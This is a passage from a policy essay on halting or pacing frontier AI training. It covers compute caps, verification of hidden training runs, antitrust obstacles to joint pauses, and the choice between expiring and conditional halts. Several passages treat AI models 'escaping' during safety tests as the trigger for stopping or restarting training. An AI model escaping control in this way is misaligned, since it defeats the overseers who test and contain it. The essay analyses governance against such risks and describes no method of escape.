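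*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes using the same reports to enforce a lasting cap instead of a halt. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. The cap is like a staged restart that stays near its first step. It needs no trigger, so it avoids false alarms and doesn't depend on noisy scores, but it slows the development of safe and dangerous models alike.

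People disagree about how easily a company or country could hide a whole training run. Anthropic worries about hidden runs, but PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, argues in *Building the Pause Button* that large runs are hard to hide. It notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips that cost $10,000 each. The chips therefore cost $250 million, not counting the building and its power supply. Both can be right, because outsiders can find a huge data center more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing.

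Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research. It would include verification because the two sides don't trust each other. At a panel in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AI panel*). This objection is weak as long as frontier training needs a few enormous data centers, because inspectors could watch those without monitoring everyone else. It would be stronger if better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary equipment.

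### Antitrust limits on agreeing to stop

Stock exchanges compete with each other, but they halt trading at the same time under SEC-approved rules. AI companies have no comparable arrangement, and a private agreement among them to pause training could be illegal.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors. But they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause in developing and releasing products looks like such an agreement.

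Felstead applies this to Alaga and Schuett's proposal. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
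|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | low, because there is no agreement | competitors may continue |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | intermediate | one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | high | courts may condemn it outright |

The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that an agreement exists. Safety is not a reliable antitrust defense either. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the harms could be catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company relying on that argument would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

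Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to Felstead, a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. New guidance from the antitrust agencies could help in the meantime.

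Like the exchanges, AI companies could also write a joint halt plan and submit it to a public agency with the power to approve, reject or amend it. The companies know the most about their own training systems, and the agency could resist terms that mainly protected them from competition. The SEC used similar power when it refused to make the market-wide circuit breaker rule permanent until the NYSE had added tests and reviews. Congress would probably have to give an agency this power over AI companies first.

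### Whether a training halt should expire

A training halt that expires on a fixed date can't quietly become an indefinite ban. Companies can plan for the restart, and nobody has to prove that a model is perfectly safe before training resumes. Leicht (2026) thinks in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position, which is more likely if the halt has no end date. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

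Long halts could also be very expensive. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* uses a model to estimate that the S&P 500 would immediately fall by about 28 percent, or between 22 and 32 percent under different assumptions. If that happened in one day, it would trigger the stock market's first Level 3 halt. The figures are speculative, but they help explain why a government might hesitate to start a halt that it didn't know how to end.

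A fixed restart date allows training to resume with nothing learned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors a global halt until researchers have justified confidence that development can continue without catastrophic risk, which it says could take decades. It concedes that people may not yet agree on the need for such a halt, and recommends building the technical and legal means to stop before deciding whether to use them.

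Exchanges set both a waiting period and a condition for reopening, but the condition gets easier to meet because the auction collar widens with every extension. This works because almost any price is acceptable once buyers and sellers agree on it. A training rule that copied this approach might allow no escapes on day 30, three on day 60 and six on day 90. The model in the true alarm example would then qualify for a restart on day 90 even if engineers had fixed nothing.

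A strict condition for restarting training can also fail. If no company can meet it, pressure on evaluators to approve a restart will grow, and they may eventually certify a model that is still dangerous. A timed halt at least avoids this false assurance, because it expires without anyone certifying the model.

One compromise would let the government's halt order expire but keep the safety tests in force. For example, the order could lapse after 180 days unless an agency published its evidence and renewed it. Officials could not prolong the halt through neglect, and companies could challenge the evidence. If the order lapsed, training would resume on 10 percent of the planned chips and stop again at the first escape.
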